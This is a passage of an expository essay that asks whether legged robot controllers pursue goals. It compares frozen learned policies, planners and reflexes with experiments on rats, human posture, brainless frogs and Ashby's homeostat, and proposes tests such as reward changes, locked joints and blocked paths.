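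In *Stretch-evoked motor responses in the brainstem are modulated by task instructions*, Nikonowicz, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction affects a muscle's earlier and later responses to a stretch. A machine bent the wrists of ten people backwards at 150 degrees a second, forty times after they heard "resist" and forty times after they heard "yield". Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the stretch, the muscle's response was larger after "resist" by 3.6 times its background activity. Between 25 and 50 milliseconds, the difference was only 0.05 times the background activity, small enough to be due to chance. The muscle was slightly less active before the "resist" trials than before the "yield" trials, so extra tension beforehand doesn't explain the result.

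Pruszynski (2014), in *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations*, reviews similar work on monkeys that had learned to pull or push a handle when it jerked. Cells in the motor cortex began to respond after about 20 milliseconds, in much the same way under either instruction. Their activity depended on the instruction from about 40 milliseconds, and muscle activity did from about 70. But *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses* found that even the earliest response in a chest muscle depended on the coming movement if people had at least 350 milliseconds to prepare and the muscle carried no load.

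The later response could still be a reflex with an adjustable strength, although physiologists often call it goal-dependent. The instruction comes before the stretch, and the nervous system can adjust the strength of a response in advance. The people in the wrist experiment had also practised each instruction forty times before the measurements began.

A robot's response to a shove is similarly divided. If the command changes at the moment of the shove, the springy joints at first resist as they would have without the change, because the motor controllers are still using the last joint targets. The new command can affect the response only when the network next updates, up to 20 milliseconds later. That would be quicker than the human muscle, but the difference in speed wouldn't be evidence that the robot is more purposeful.

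### A platform that makes the usual response harmful

In 1976 the physiologist Lewis Nashner published an experiment that varied whether contracting the calf muscles helped people keep their balance. His twelve subjects stood on a movable platform. When the platform slides backwards, the body sways forwards and the calf muscles stretch. Contracting them pulls the body upright. When the platform tilts toes-up, the same muscles stretch, but the body sways backwards and contracting them pulls it further off balance.

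Five of the subjects steadied themselves with a calf response that began about 120 milliseconds after the stretch. When the platform's movement unexpectedly changed, the response did not change at first, and these five often swayed more than the others. Over the next three to five trials they adjusted its strength, always in the direction that reduced the sway. Four patients with damage to the cerebellum had trouble making this adjustment.

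Nashner thought that the subjects had turned down one reflex because it no longer helped. Keshner, Allum and Pfaltz (1987), in *Postural coactivation and adaptation in the sway stabilizing responses*, disagreed. They gave people ten toe-up tilts in a row, each of about three degrees, and compared the first three with the other seven. The calf response faded, but so did the responses of the shin and neck muscles. They concluded that the whole system was getting used to the tilts. If so, the calf response might have faded even if it had been useful. But Nashner also reported that the calf response grew when it became helpful, which getting used to the tilts wouldn't explain.

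Another problem with treating the study as evidence of a goal is that the subjects felt themselves sway, so every trial showed them what their response did. This corresponds to the test in the rat experiments in which the machine delivers the bad food, where even a habit can decline. The subjects clearly learned from the outcome, but their response needn't have depended on an outcome they expected.

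### Predictions for three controllers

Each of these experiments has a counterpart for a robot. For comparison, suppose a robot has a real reflex that brakes with 100 N for half a second whenever its accelerometer registers a shove from behind. On a 50 kg body this removes 1 m/s of forward speed, so the reflex cancels a shove of 50 N·s as well as a policy does.

The table lists predictions of what happens after such a shove at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. The simplified velocity model stands in for the frozen policy, and the planning controller has a cost function that produces the same recovery until someone changes it.

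| Change | Braking reflex | Frozen policy | Planning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command rises to 2 m/s in mid-recovery | Brakes to 1 m/s | Speeds up to 2 m/s | Speeds up to 2 m/s |
| Velocity error no longer matters in the reward or cost | Brakes to 1 m/s | Returns to 1 m/s | Stops correcting its speed at once |
| Velocity reading is 0.3 m/s too high | Brakes to 1 m/s | Settles at 0.7 m/s | Settles at 0.7 m/s |
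| One joint works in reverse | Brakes too weakly every time | Recovers too slowly every time | Recovers too slowly until its model changes |

### Changing the command in mid-recovery

Suppose the operator raises the command to 2 m/s a quarter of a second after the shove. The policy's robot has slowed to 1.61 m/s by then. Its force switches from 61 N backwards to 39 N forwards, and after another quarter of a second the robot is moving at 1.76 m/s. The reflex robot has braked to 1 m/s in the same time, because its braking doesn't depend on the command.

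A trained policy should respond much as the model does. The training program both pushes the robots and changes their commands, so the two sometimes coincide. If the command changes every ten seconds regardless of the pushes, about one push in ten is followed by a new command within a second. Across thousands of simulated robots, this gives the policy a lot of practice with the combination. Researchers have measured tracking of new commands and recovery from pushes well, but they don't seem to have tested what happens when the command is deliberately changed shortly after a push.

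This result would rule out a fixed braking routine, but it wouldn't distinguish the policy from a thermostat, which also stops heating when someone turns down the dial.

Whether the change of command counts as devaluation is debatable. It looks like devaluation in terms of the training reward, because walking at 1 m/s earns almost nothing under a command of 2 m/s. The robot also stops the behaviour that produced that speed.

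But the policy has already practised under both speed commands, with a reward for the right speed each time. A comparable rat would have learned to press the left lever under a green light and the right lever under a red one. Changing levers when the light changes would not show that the rat is thinking of the food, since a separate learned response to each light is enough to explain it. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never pressed the lever for food that made them ill, so they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food elsewhere.

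A new command is therefore better described as a new cue. A command outside the training range would be a harder test, though a network may handle that too by extending a smooth trend. Unlike the robot, people can usually act on the news that an outcome has lost its value without having practised for it.

### Changing the reward after training

A real devaluation test keeps the command the same and changes the value of the recovered speed. If the experimenter rewrites the reward formula but freezes the policy, the same simulated robot will respond to the same shove with exactly the same joint targets as before.

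The strength of the planning controller's correction is √(q/r), where q is the penalty on velocity error and r is the penalty on force. If the experimenter sets q to zero, the correction is also zero, and in the simplified model the robot keeps walking at 2 m/s after the first shove. A real planner would still avoid falling and save effort, so it would probably drift to whatever speed took the least effort. The free food in the rat experiment suggests a control. If the planner also has a penalty for tilting a tray, removing that penalty and keeping q should not change how it recovers its speed.

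Freezing the robot's weights, like withholding food from the rat, prevents learning from the outcome during the test. If training continued under the new reward, the policy would change too, but only after the algorithm had scored some recoveries as worthless. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulation of such a test on a learning program. The program, an artificial rat, first receives a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and going to the food tray, and then the food's value changes to −1.

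The planner arguably passes too easily, because someone can change its q and r just as someone can change the policy's command. An engineer could even write the square-root formula directly into the robot, with q and r as inputs, and the robot would pass without any search, because the test only detects whether behaviour depends on an outcome's present worth. Unlike the policy, though, the formula gives the right response for values of q that nobody has ever tried on the robot.

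Some recent robots fall between the two. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes policies that accept a reward as a prompt, "without additional learning or planning". A separate calculation turns the reward formula into a list of numbers, which the network receives as an input. A changed reward can therefore affect these policies even when the network is frozen, although it cannot affect a frozen network in an ordinary velocity-tracking policy.

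*BFM-Zero* (2025) tested such a model on a real Unitree G1 robot. Without further training, the robot performed tasks specified by simple reward formulas for its body's velocity, the height of its pelvis or the position of its arms. This is the closest experimental result to the reward-change test, but the researchers showed only a few selected tasks and judged the results by eye. They didn't push the robot and then stop rewarding the speed it had recovered.

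The result is stronger evidence when the reward differs more from those used in training. If training covered many similar prompts, the prompt is a very flexible command, and the comparison with coloured lights applies again. A better test would use a reward unlike any in training, such as one for walking at 1 m/s on the way out and 0.5 m/s on the way back.

### A false velocity reading

If the velocity reading is 0.3 m/s too high, a policy that depends entirely on it should settle at 0.7 m/s. So should a planner, because it starts each search from the measured speed. If either system gives equal weight to the false reading and a correct estimate from the legs, the error in its speed estimate is halved and it settles at 0.85 m/s.

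The reflex robot brakes as usual because it doesn't use the reading. The test therefore separates it from the other two, much as blocking the sensor does in Powers's test for a controlled variable. But responding to a false reading is no evidence against having a goal. A driver with a faulty speedometer drives at the wrong speed while still trying to reach a destination.

Many policies, including the humanoid one in *Keep on Going* (2025), don't receive the body's speed as an input, so an experimenter who wanted to fake a higher speed would have to falsify several other inputs consistently. The simulated quadruped in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) is easier to test because three of its 34 inputs are the body's velocity.

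The closest measurements come from security research, which aims to make the robot fail. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), a humanoid reached its destination in all eight undisturbed runs, but 30 of 40 runs with false signals or interfering commands went wrong. Some of the falls followed false tilt readings. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that carefully chosen false readings drove a real wheeled robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs, while random errors of the same size did so in none of five.

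These studies confirm that behaviour depends on the signals, but they count failures and don't measure how quickly a robot settles. They suggest testing with a constant offset, because random errors may have little effect. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) adds a reason for changing one thing at a time. It cites work in which combined small disturbances to the command, the readings and the body made a trained quadruped fall, although disturbances of a single kind had not.

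### Reversing the effect of a joint

The robot's equivalent of the tilting platform is an ankle with reversed commands. Whenever the network commands five degrees of toes-down from the neutral position, the software delivers five degrees of toes-up. Staying upright is as valuable as before, but the network's usual response now works against it.

How bad this is depends on how much the ankle contributes. If it normally supplies a share s of the correcting force, the rest of the body supplies 1 − s, and the ankle now works against it:

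effective k = k(1 − s) − ks = k(1 − 2s)

With s = 0.2, k drops from 100 to 60 N·s/m, and the speed error one second after the shove is 0.30 m/s instead of 0.14. If s is above 0.5, the error grows. A real robot's ankles also help keep its body upright, so the robot might well fall before its speed mattered. A sensible test would first weaken the joint's effect, then reverse it only in small steps.

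A single recovery is little evidence either way, because a robot can stay upright even with a slower correction. The test should measure how the response changes from one push to the next. A policy without memory should do as badly on the twentieth push as on the first, apart from differences caused by where the robot was in its stride. Nashner's five human subjects, by contrast, had adjusted by about the fifth trial.

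The planner doesn't necessarily do better, because its model still describes a normal ankle. It commands a braking force of 100 N and gets 60. Searching again from the new speed doesn't help while the model is wrong. If the engineers correct the model, the planner turns its ankle the other way on the next push. A planner needs its cost function to respond when the worth of an outcome changes, but it also needs an accurate model to respond when the effects of its actions change, so it can pass the reward test and fail this one.

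No one seems to have published an experiment with a reversed joint on a walking robot. *Modulations of stretch reflex by altering visuomotor contexts* reports something similar in people, with a milder change. When the researchers rotated the visual feedback of the wrist's movement, the later response to a stretched wrist muscle became smaller.

### Memory and further training

Memory changes the prediction for the reversed joint even if the weights stay frozen, because a network that receives its own recent outputs and their results has enough information to detect that the ankle is working backwards. Liu's policy receives the last second of observations, so it might correct itself within one push. If the next push came five seconds later, it would have to start again. A frozen policy can improve from push to push, as Nashner's subjects did, only if its memory lasts from one push to the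 next.

Several frozen networks already adapt in this way to milder changes. The humanoid controller in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) changes its gait on slopes and sand, using its record of target states and the states it reached. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents a single long-memory policy that controls legged and wheeled robots of various builds and improves as it gains experience with each one.

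*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) examines how context length affects the control of simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Early in training, its network stabilized none of the systems with a context length of 1, and did better as the context grew to 25. After more training, it could handle some systems with almost no context, apparently by using what it had memorized. Unfamiliar machines remained difficult. On one set, the success rate with a context length of 50 was only 22%, compared with 14% for an older type of network with memory. A robot with a reversed joint is probably unfamiliar to most policies, so a long memory makes adaptation possible but far from certain.

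Memory doesn't help the policy adapt to a changed reward. The robot can sense that its ankle moves the wrong way, but its joint and balance readings don't show that walking at 1 m/s no longer earns a reward. To adapt, the policy would need the reward as an input and training in which the reward sometimes changed.

A policy that keeps learning after training can adjust to either change. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) fit a learned model of the robot's physics to the conditions in which the robot works, then use it to train the policy further. Their two-legged robots coped with a load of 80% of their own weight and with an oily floor. These conditions changed the effect of the robots' actions but not the value of walking.

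Retraining the policy in the same way with a new reward should gradually eliminate a recovery that no longer increases reward. After enough pushes, the retrained policy and the planner might behave alike, so the test should record the response to the first push after the change. The planner should already have stopped correcting its speed, while a policy that has not yet learned from the new reward should still return to 1 m/s.

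## Testing whether the robot finds other means and looks ahead

Devaluation changes the value of an outcome. An experimenter can also leave the value unchanged and block the usual way of reaching the outcome. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1918), which he finished in 1890, William James thought that people ordinarily distinguish intelligent from mechanical behaviour this way. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo also takes the straightest path to Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James concluded that Romeo's end is fixed and his path can vary, while the filings follow a fixed path and whether they reach the end depends on accidents.

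In his other pair of examples, James compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar. A frog that needs to breathe also swims straight up into the jar, but it then explores until it has gone back down and out under the rim. It has to move away from the air for a while before it can reach it.

### A robot that walks into a wall

If an operator commands 1 m/s and the robot walks straight into a wall, its velocity error stays at 1 m/s. In the simplified velocity model with k = 100 N·s/m, the robot then pushes on the wall with 100 N until its battery runs out, much like the filings. If the controller also accumulates its error, with c = 50 N/m, the force grows by 50 N every second, and the feet of a 50 kg robot on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 start to slip after about four seconds.

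The robot has a speed to keep but no destination, so it isn't obvious what would count as a way round the wall. The command is relative to the robot's body, so a robot that turns left and walks along the wall at 1 m/s obeys it perfectly once it has turned. This can also happen by accident, because hitting the wall at an angle may turn the robot, as it would turn a drifting boat. An outer heading loop makes the test stricter by commanding a turn back whenever the robot leaves its original heading. The robot then has to sidestep along the wall, with a larger velocity error than before, until it can walk forward again.

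The tracking reward favours sidestepping if the wall is narrow enough. With σ = 0.25, a robot gets a reward of 1 per step for perfect tracking and 0.018 when pressed against the wall. Sidestepping at 1 m/s gives only 0.0003 per step, but the robot can get the full reward again once it clears the wall. With a discount of 0.99 per step and 50 steps a second, the detour gives more total reward than pushing if it takes less than eight seconds. But a policy trained only on open ground could not have learned this, and it probably keeps pushing.

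### Policies that sense the terrain

Roboticists call a policy blind if it receives readings only from the robot's own body, and perceptive if it also receives depth images or a map of the ground. According to *Learning Terrain-Aware Whole-Body Control for Perceptive Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026), blind policies adapt to terrain by reacting to collisions, which can leave a robot trapped.

No one seems to have published how often blind or sighted policies get stuck at a plain wall. Most comparisons count falls, collisions and completed courses. *VB-Com* (2025) studied a humanoid controller that combines a blind policy with a sighted one. The blind policy alone completed 83.76% of its goals, so it can have gotten stuck on at most about 16%, and some of those failures were presumably falls. It also collided more often than the sighted policy did when given accurate information. *No More Blind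 Spots* (2025) found that a two-legged robot with a depth camera outperformed blind versions, especially on difficult stairs and blocks.

*Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts stuck robots. A trial counts as stuck if the robot neither walks off the test terrain in time nor fails through an undesirable contact. The paper's policy got stuck less often than two others, but all three sensed the terrain, so the result doesn't show what sensing contributes.

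*Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (Kim, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest case to Romeo's wall. A network uses a velocity command and a height map to choose where the two-legged robot Cassie should step. Cassie can step around an obstacle without a sideways command, but it can also get stuck stepping in place.

The reward formula may explain this. When the command is 0.5 m/s straight ahead, the robot earns 0.75 points from the velocity terms for walking freely, 0.43 for stepping in place in front of a box, and 0.32 for sidestepping at 0.3 m/s. Any detour therefore lowers the reward at first and raises it only once the robot can walk freely again.

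Stepping round a box is weak evidence of goal pursuit here, because Kim and colleagues trained the network among 30 to 40 obstacles at a time. It may simply have learned to sidestep when the height map shows a box. A better test would be an unfamiliar shape, such as a U-shaped dead end that the robot has to back out of, like the frog under the jar. In training, Kim and colleagues commanded the robot to walk backward only on flat ground.

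An experimenter could train another policy in such dead ends to check that the robot's body and sensors make escape possible. The most likely confound is luck, since a robot that keeps bumping and staggering may eventually stumble out. Running the policy being tested with a blank height map shows how long that takes. If the robot steps in place until the trial ends, or escapes no sooner than it does with the blank map, the result counts against goal pursuit.

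### The frog's other foot

The classic experiment on blocked means used a frog without a brain. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes how later physiologists repeated it. They destroyed the frog's brain but left the spinal cord, hung the animal from a hook and touched its thigh with paper dipped in acid. The frog wiped the acid away with one foot. They rinsed the frog, waited five minutes, cut off that foot and applied the acid again. The frog then typically used its other foot or rubbed its thigh against a nearby surface.

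The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published the original experiment in 1853 and concluded that the spinal cord is itself conscious. James reports that Pflüger and his English ally George Henry Lewes reasoned as follows. If irritated skin sets off the right leg as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun, then after the right foot is cut off, the stump should wave in the air and nothing would make the left leg move. But if the right leg moved in order to remove the acid, the frog would naturally try something else when that failed.

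The philosopher Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system could have learned these responses before the operation. His frog resembles a frozen policy, because experience shaped its responses but can no longer change them. Pflüger's side could point to positions that hardly any frog can have practised. When an experimenter laid a brainless frog on its back, held one leg straight up and put acid on that leg, the frog raised its other leg to the same odd position and wiped. However, a trained network also responds sensibly to many inputs it never received in training, because it generalizes from similar ones. An unpractised movement therefore does not prove that the system is choosing means to an end.

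A simpler explanation is that the frog has two reflexes. In James's account, the stump often moves uselessly first, then there is a pause, "as if for deliberation", and then the other foot wipes. Acid on the right thigh would trigger the right leg, and acid still there some seconds later would trigger the left. The acid stays on longer after a failed wipe, so the frog would change feet without anything in it representing a clean thigh. A substitute movement therefore doesn't rule out a reflex, even as strictly defined here.

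We could learn more by repeating the test on the same frog. If the frog is relying on two fixed reflexes, the stump should move first every time and the pause should stay about as long. If it takes account of its missing foot, it should use the other one straight away.

Klein argues that further experiments gradually settled which movements a frog can make when particular parts of its brain are missing, but could not directly settle whether the spinal cord is conscious. The dispute about goals is easier to test because it concerns what the frog would do under other conditions.

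### Locking a joint

Locking a joint that always worked in training is the robot equivalent of cutting off the foot. The experimenter locks one knee at its current angle, gives the robot a series of identical shoves, and measures the velocity error after each.

If the knee normally supplies a fifth of the correcting force, locking it lowers k from 100 to 80 N·s/m. One second after a shove that adds 1 m/s, the error is 0.20 m/s instead of 0.14. The test is whether the other joints make up the difference, and how soon. The table's values for the fifth push are only an example.

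| Adjustment | Error after push 1 | Push 5 | Push 20 | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.14 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0.14 m/s | The network senses the stuck joint and uses the others more |
| Gradual | 0.20 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.14 m/s | Memory that lasts between pushes, or further training |
| Absent | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | Unchanged responses in the joints that still work |

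The robot in the last row has lost some of its strength but still recovers from every push, so someone who counted only falls would wrongly conclude that it had found other means. This is the most likely confound, and it is worst for joints that contribute little.

One control is a policy trained with the knee locked, which shows how well the robot can recover in that condition. Another is to lock the knee but feed the network false readings of normal movement. If the network compensated immediately with true readings but doesn't with false ones, it was using its sensors to detect the fault. The clearest evidence against goal pursuit would be that the original network still doesn't adjust to the locked knee, even though the specially trained policy recovers better.

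Even if the robot compensates immediately, the result is ambiguous, because researchers often vary the robot's body during training to prepare the policy for real hardware. Kim and colleagues varied joint damping between 0.5 and 2.5 times its normal value. A locked joint is like one with infinite damping, far outside that range, but a policy may have learned a general response to stiff joints that also works for a locked one.

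An undamaged humanoid run by He and colleagues substituted a hop for an ordinary step. It was crossing a row of stepping stones when a command that drifted to the left made it put its right foot where the left foot had no room to land. The robot hopped, swapped feet in the air and reached the next stone with its right foot. The researchers call such movements reflexes. Nobody designed this one, but training on stepping stones may well have produced the same situation many times, in which case the hop is as well practised as an ordinary step.

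### A second loop that changes the first

In the gradual case, something has to change how the robot responds from one push to the next. In *Design for a Brain*, W. Ross Ashby (1952) described a very simple mechanism that can do this, which he called *ultrastability*. An inner loop provides ordinary feedback. An outer loop does nothing while the important variables stay within set limits. When one of them crosses its limit, the outer loop keeps changing the inner loop's settings until the variable stays within its limits again.

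Ashby built the homeostat to demonstrate it. The machine has four pivoted magnets that act on one another through electric currents. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from its central position, a switch steps to a new setting, which changes how strongly and in which direction the other magnets act on it. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers. The four switches have 25 positions each, which gives 390,625 combinations.

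He then reversed a connection, so that the feedback drove a magnet away from the centre. The first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he hadn't thought of doing when he built the machine. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but became unstable when he removed it.

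Ashby compares this with an autopilot whose connections to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft, are reversed. An ordinary autopilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. An ultrastable one would change its settings when the roll became too large, and keep changing them until the plane levelled out.

Making many such tries would be impractical for a walking robot. If any of a quadruped's twelve joints might be working in reverse, there are 4,096 possible combinations of directions. Random search would need 4,096 tries on average, which would take more than an hour at one per second, and most would end in a fall. If the robot could test each joint separately, about two dozen tries would be enough. Ashby's later chapters deal with a similar problem, because he found his principle inadequate for large systems with the wrong structure.

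A robot can also use predictions to guide its search. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues first used a simulation to build a large map of gaits for a six-legged robot. After they damaged or removed a leg, the robot tried a promising gait, used the result to update its predictions for similar gaits, and then chose the next one. It found a way to walk in less than two minutes. This comes closer to goal pursuit than the homeostat does, because the robot selects each gait for its expected speed.

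How the errors change from push to push can help distinguish these mechanisms. A random search should give erratic results, with some recoveries worse than the first, and then settle abruptly. Gradual retraining should improve recovery more smoothly. Either pattern would show that past outcomes change the robot's response, which a fixed reflex can't do. But the homeostat changes a setting only after it has failed, without predicting what the next one will do.

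A network with frozen weights can still have an outer loop, because its memory can take the place of the homeostat's switches. Ashby points out that the homeostat as a whole, switches included, also follows one fixed law. Its behaviour seems to change only if an observer watches the magnets and ignores the switches.

The closest recent result for legged robots is probably *LocoFormer*, a long-memory policy from 2025 that kept robots moving after motor failures. In extreme cases, it also did better in later episodes after falling in earlier ones. But its training covered a great variety of artificially generated robots, and so included adapting to unfamiliar bodies. A blocked-means test, as defined here, would need a fault unlike anything in that training.

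### Slowing down before the shove

The frog and the homeostat both respond to something that has already gone wrong. Given a warning, a system that pursues a goal could act beforehand. Suppose a lamp lights up half a second before every shove from behind, and the planning controller's model includes this. In the simplified model, the planner's best response is to slow from 1 to 0.57 m/s before the shove arrives. The shove then takes the robot to 1.57 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The total cost is 43% lower than without the warning, even though slowing down creates a velocity error before anything disturbs the robot.

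An ordinary velocity-tracking policy can't do this because it has no input for the lamp. Regular timing between pushes could also serve as a warning, and Spoljaric and colleagues pushed their robots every six seconds in training. But a policy with only one second of history can't time a six-second interval.

If engineers add the lamp as an input during training, the policy will probably learn to brace, because a braced robot strays less from the commanded speed. The lamp is then a cue for slowing down, just as a coloured light can be a rat's cue for pressing a particular lever. To find out whether the bracing depends on the expected shove, the experimenter has to change what the signal indicates. It could indicate the shove's direction and the time until it arrives, with some combinations left out of training. For a shove from the front, the planner should speed up to 1.43 m/s. With a full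 second's notice of a shove from behind, it should still be moving at 0.84 m/s after half a second and slow to 0.51 m/s by the end.

The most likely confound is general caution, in which the robot slows down at any unusual input. A second lamp that signals nothing would control for this. If the robot did nothing before the shove, or slowed down regardless of the direction signaled, that would count against goal pursuit. Even correct bracing in the new combinations might only mean that the network has interpolated smoothly between trained cases, so the combinations should be well outside the trained range.

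*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) distinguishes advanced forms of goal-directedness from simple ones by whether the system looks ahead. It uses the free energy principle, which describes organisms as reducing the surprise in their sensory input, relative to a model of how that input arises. The criterion is the model's *temporal depth*, or how far it reaches into the past and future. Negative feedback alone needs little depth, but planning requires a model of what would follow from actions the system has not taken. With such a model, a goal is an intended future state that may never come about, so on this view people can have goals but the weather can't.

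The planning controller meets this criterion, but the frozen policy apparently doesn't, because it computes its next joint targets without comparing alternatives. Its training did take the future into account, though, which makes temporal depth hard to judge from behaviour.

### Two seconds ahead

With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its value, a reward two steps away for 98%, and so on. At 50 steps a second, the weights fall like this:

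| Time until the reward | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, or two seconds. Two seconds is therefore a fair summary of the time horizon in training, although there is no sharp limit.

The critic, the second network that engineers discard after training, lets later outcomes influence which earlier actions the policy learns. If a certain way of landing on one foot leads to a fall a second later, the critic learns to predict little reward after that landing. An action that leads to the landing then brings less reward than predicted, so the algorithm makes that action rarer. The same process extends to still earlier actions. The trained policy therefore avoids the bad landing as soon as its inputs resemble those that used to precede it, without searching through possible futures.

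An experimenter could test this at a fork in the path. One branch is rough and slows the robot to half its commanded 1 m/s for one second. The other is smooth but leads to a fall some time later. With σ = 0.25, the robot loses about as much reward on the rough branch as it would earn in half a second of perfect walking. If it falls after t seconds, it loses all later reward, which after discounting equals 2 × 0.99^(50t) seconds of perfect walking. The two losses are equal at t = 2.8 seconds. A fully trained policy should therefore take the rough branch if the fall is two seconds away and the smooth one if it is four seconds away. Taking the smooth branch would look short-sighted, but with the fall four seconds away it maximizes the discounted reward used in training.

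A separate penalty for falling changes the limit. He and colleagues set theirs at 200 points, forty times the 5 points for a step of perfect forward and sideways tracking. Adding a penalty worth forty perfect steps to the example raises the limit from 2.8 to 3.4 seconds.

The robot also has to sense the danger in time, and a failure to do so is the most likely confound. The height map that Kim and colleagues use is only 1.6 m across, so at their highest commanded speed, 0.8 m/s, the robot would cross it in two seconds. If the robot walks toward a fall four seconds away, the danger may not yet be on its map. As a control, the experimenter can vary the distance to the danger while showing the robot the whole path from the start.

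A study by He and colleagues reports two cases consistent with a robot giving up some tracking reward to avoid a fall. When simulated robots had to cross gaps under low speed commands, they hesitated, which increased their velocity error. On a narrow beam, under a command to turn, the part of the network that selects terrain kept its attention on the beam rather than the ground beside it. The researchers take this to mean that the policy can refuse a command it can't safely follow. But the robots had trained on gaps and beams, so neither behaviour requires foresight at run time.

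A danger the robot never met in training should show whether it looks ahead at run time. Suppose the floor gives way one second after the robot steps on any part painted blue, and no floor in training did so. Engineers can add this rule to a planner's model, and the robot should then avoid the blue floor from its first trial. A frozen policy can't use the rule unless it has an input for it. If the robot took precautions only against dangers it had met in training, that would be evidence against run-time foresight. A control trial with blue paint on solid floor, before the rule takes effect, would check whether the robot avoids anything blue.

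Reacting to something further ahead doesn't show that the robot is searching, though. A planner that searches only one second ahead won't react to a fall two seconds away unless its cost function includes an estimate of what happens after the search ends, while the trained policy might slow down in time. The same planner would also stay in the U-shaped dead end, because every way out only increases its velocity error during that one second.

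### Stopping and giving up

Finding other means and looking ahead both concern what happens on the way to a goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also set conditions for how an action begins and ends. A goal-directed action has to start in relation to its goal, so someone who happens to find a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking toward it. While under way, the action has to adjust to disturbances and be able to change strategy at an obstacle. It also has to end in a way that depends on the goal. The agent moves on to something else if it succeeds, and otherwise tries again with some change, tries other means, or gives up and turns to another goal.

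Repeating an action can serve a goal, as when someone knocks on a door several times, but a faulty washing machine that runs the same program over and over has no goal that the repetition serves. Barandiaran and Rama also reject the idea that any attractor is a goal, because death would then be the ultimate goal of every living thing.

A single push recovery begins with the push, continues with steps adapted to it, and ends when the velocity error is gone and the extra-long steps stop. But a thermostat's heating also starts and stops with the temperature error. Tracking a velocity has no built-in end, since a robot that has kept 1 m/s for an hour is no closer to finishing than it was after a minute.

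The lack of an endpoint alone seems a poor reason to deny that the robot has a goal. A tightrope walker's effort to stay balanced has no endpoint during the walk either. Engineers can also easily give the robot one, for example with an outer program that lowers the commanded speed to zero as the robot reaches its destination. That wouldn't persuade Barandiaran and Rama, who say that a robot that halts after a task may only have followed a sequence of instructions that an observer regards as complete.

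Giving up is the better test, because it requires some record of failure. A policy without memory can't give up at a wall, since the network receives the same input on the thousandth step against it as on the tenth. A policy with one second of memory can't give up after ten failed seconds either. The robot needs a record that lasts the full ten seconds, though it could be as simple as a timer.

An experimenter can compare the wall with a rope to test whether the robot stops because it is failing or because a timer runs out. In the simplified model, a rope that pulls back with 80 N leaves the robot moving forward at only 0.2 m/s, while its legs push almost as hard as they do against the wall. A robot that responds to its lack of progress should persist longer on the rope. One that stops because of a timer or hot motors should stop after about the same time in both cases, which would count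 against goal pursuit. Pushing against the wall until the battery runs out would also count against it.

A robot could also learn to stand still at walls because training penalized wasted effort. It would then stop soon after every contact because it was trained to respond to that cue, not because its attempts had failed. Starting the robot against the wall and varying how much the wall gives way would help detect this, because a robot that responds to progress should push for longer when the wall moves a little.

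Even a robot that passed would not fully satisfy Barandiaran and Rama. In one of their examples, a party guest looks for ginger ale in the fridge and the pantry, then goes out to a shop and a café. After each failure, the guest turns to another means or another goal, depending on what the drink was for. A robot with a single commanded speed has no further purpose that the speed serves and nothing else to turn to, so on their account its stopping would not count as giving up.
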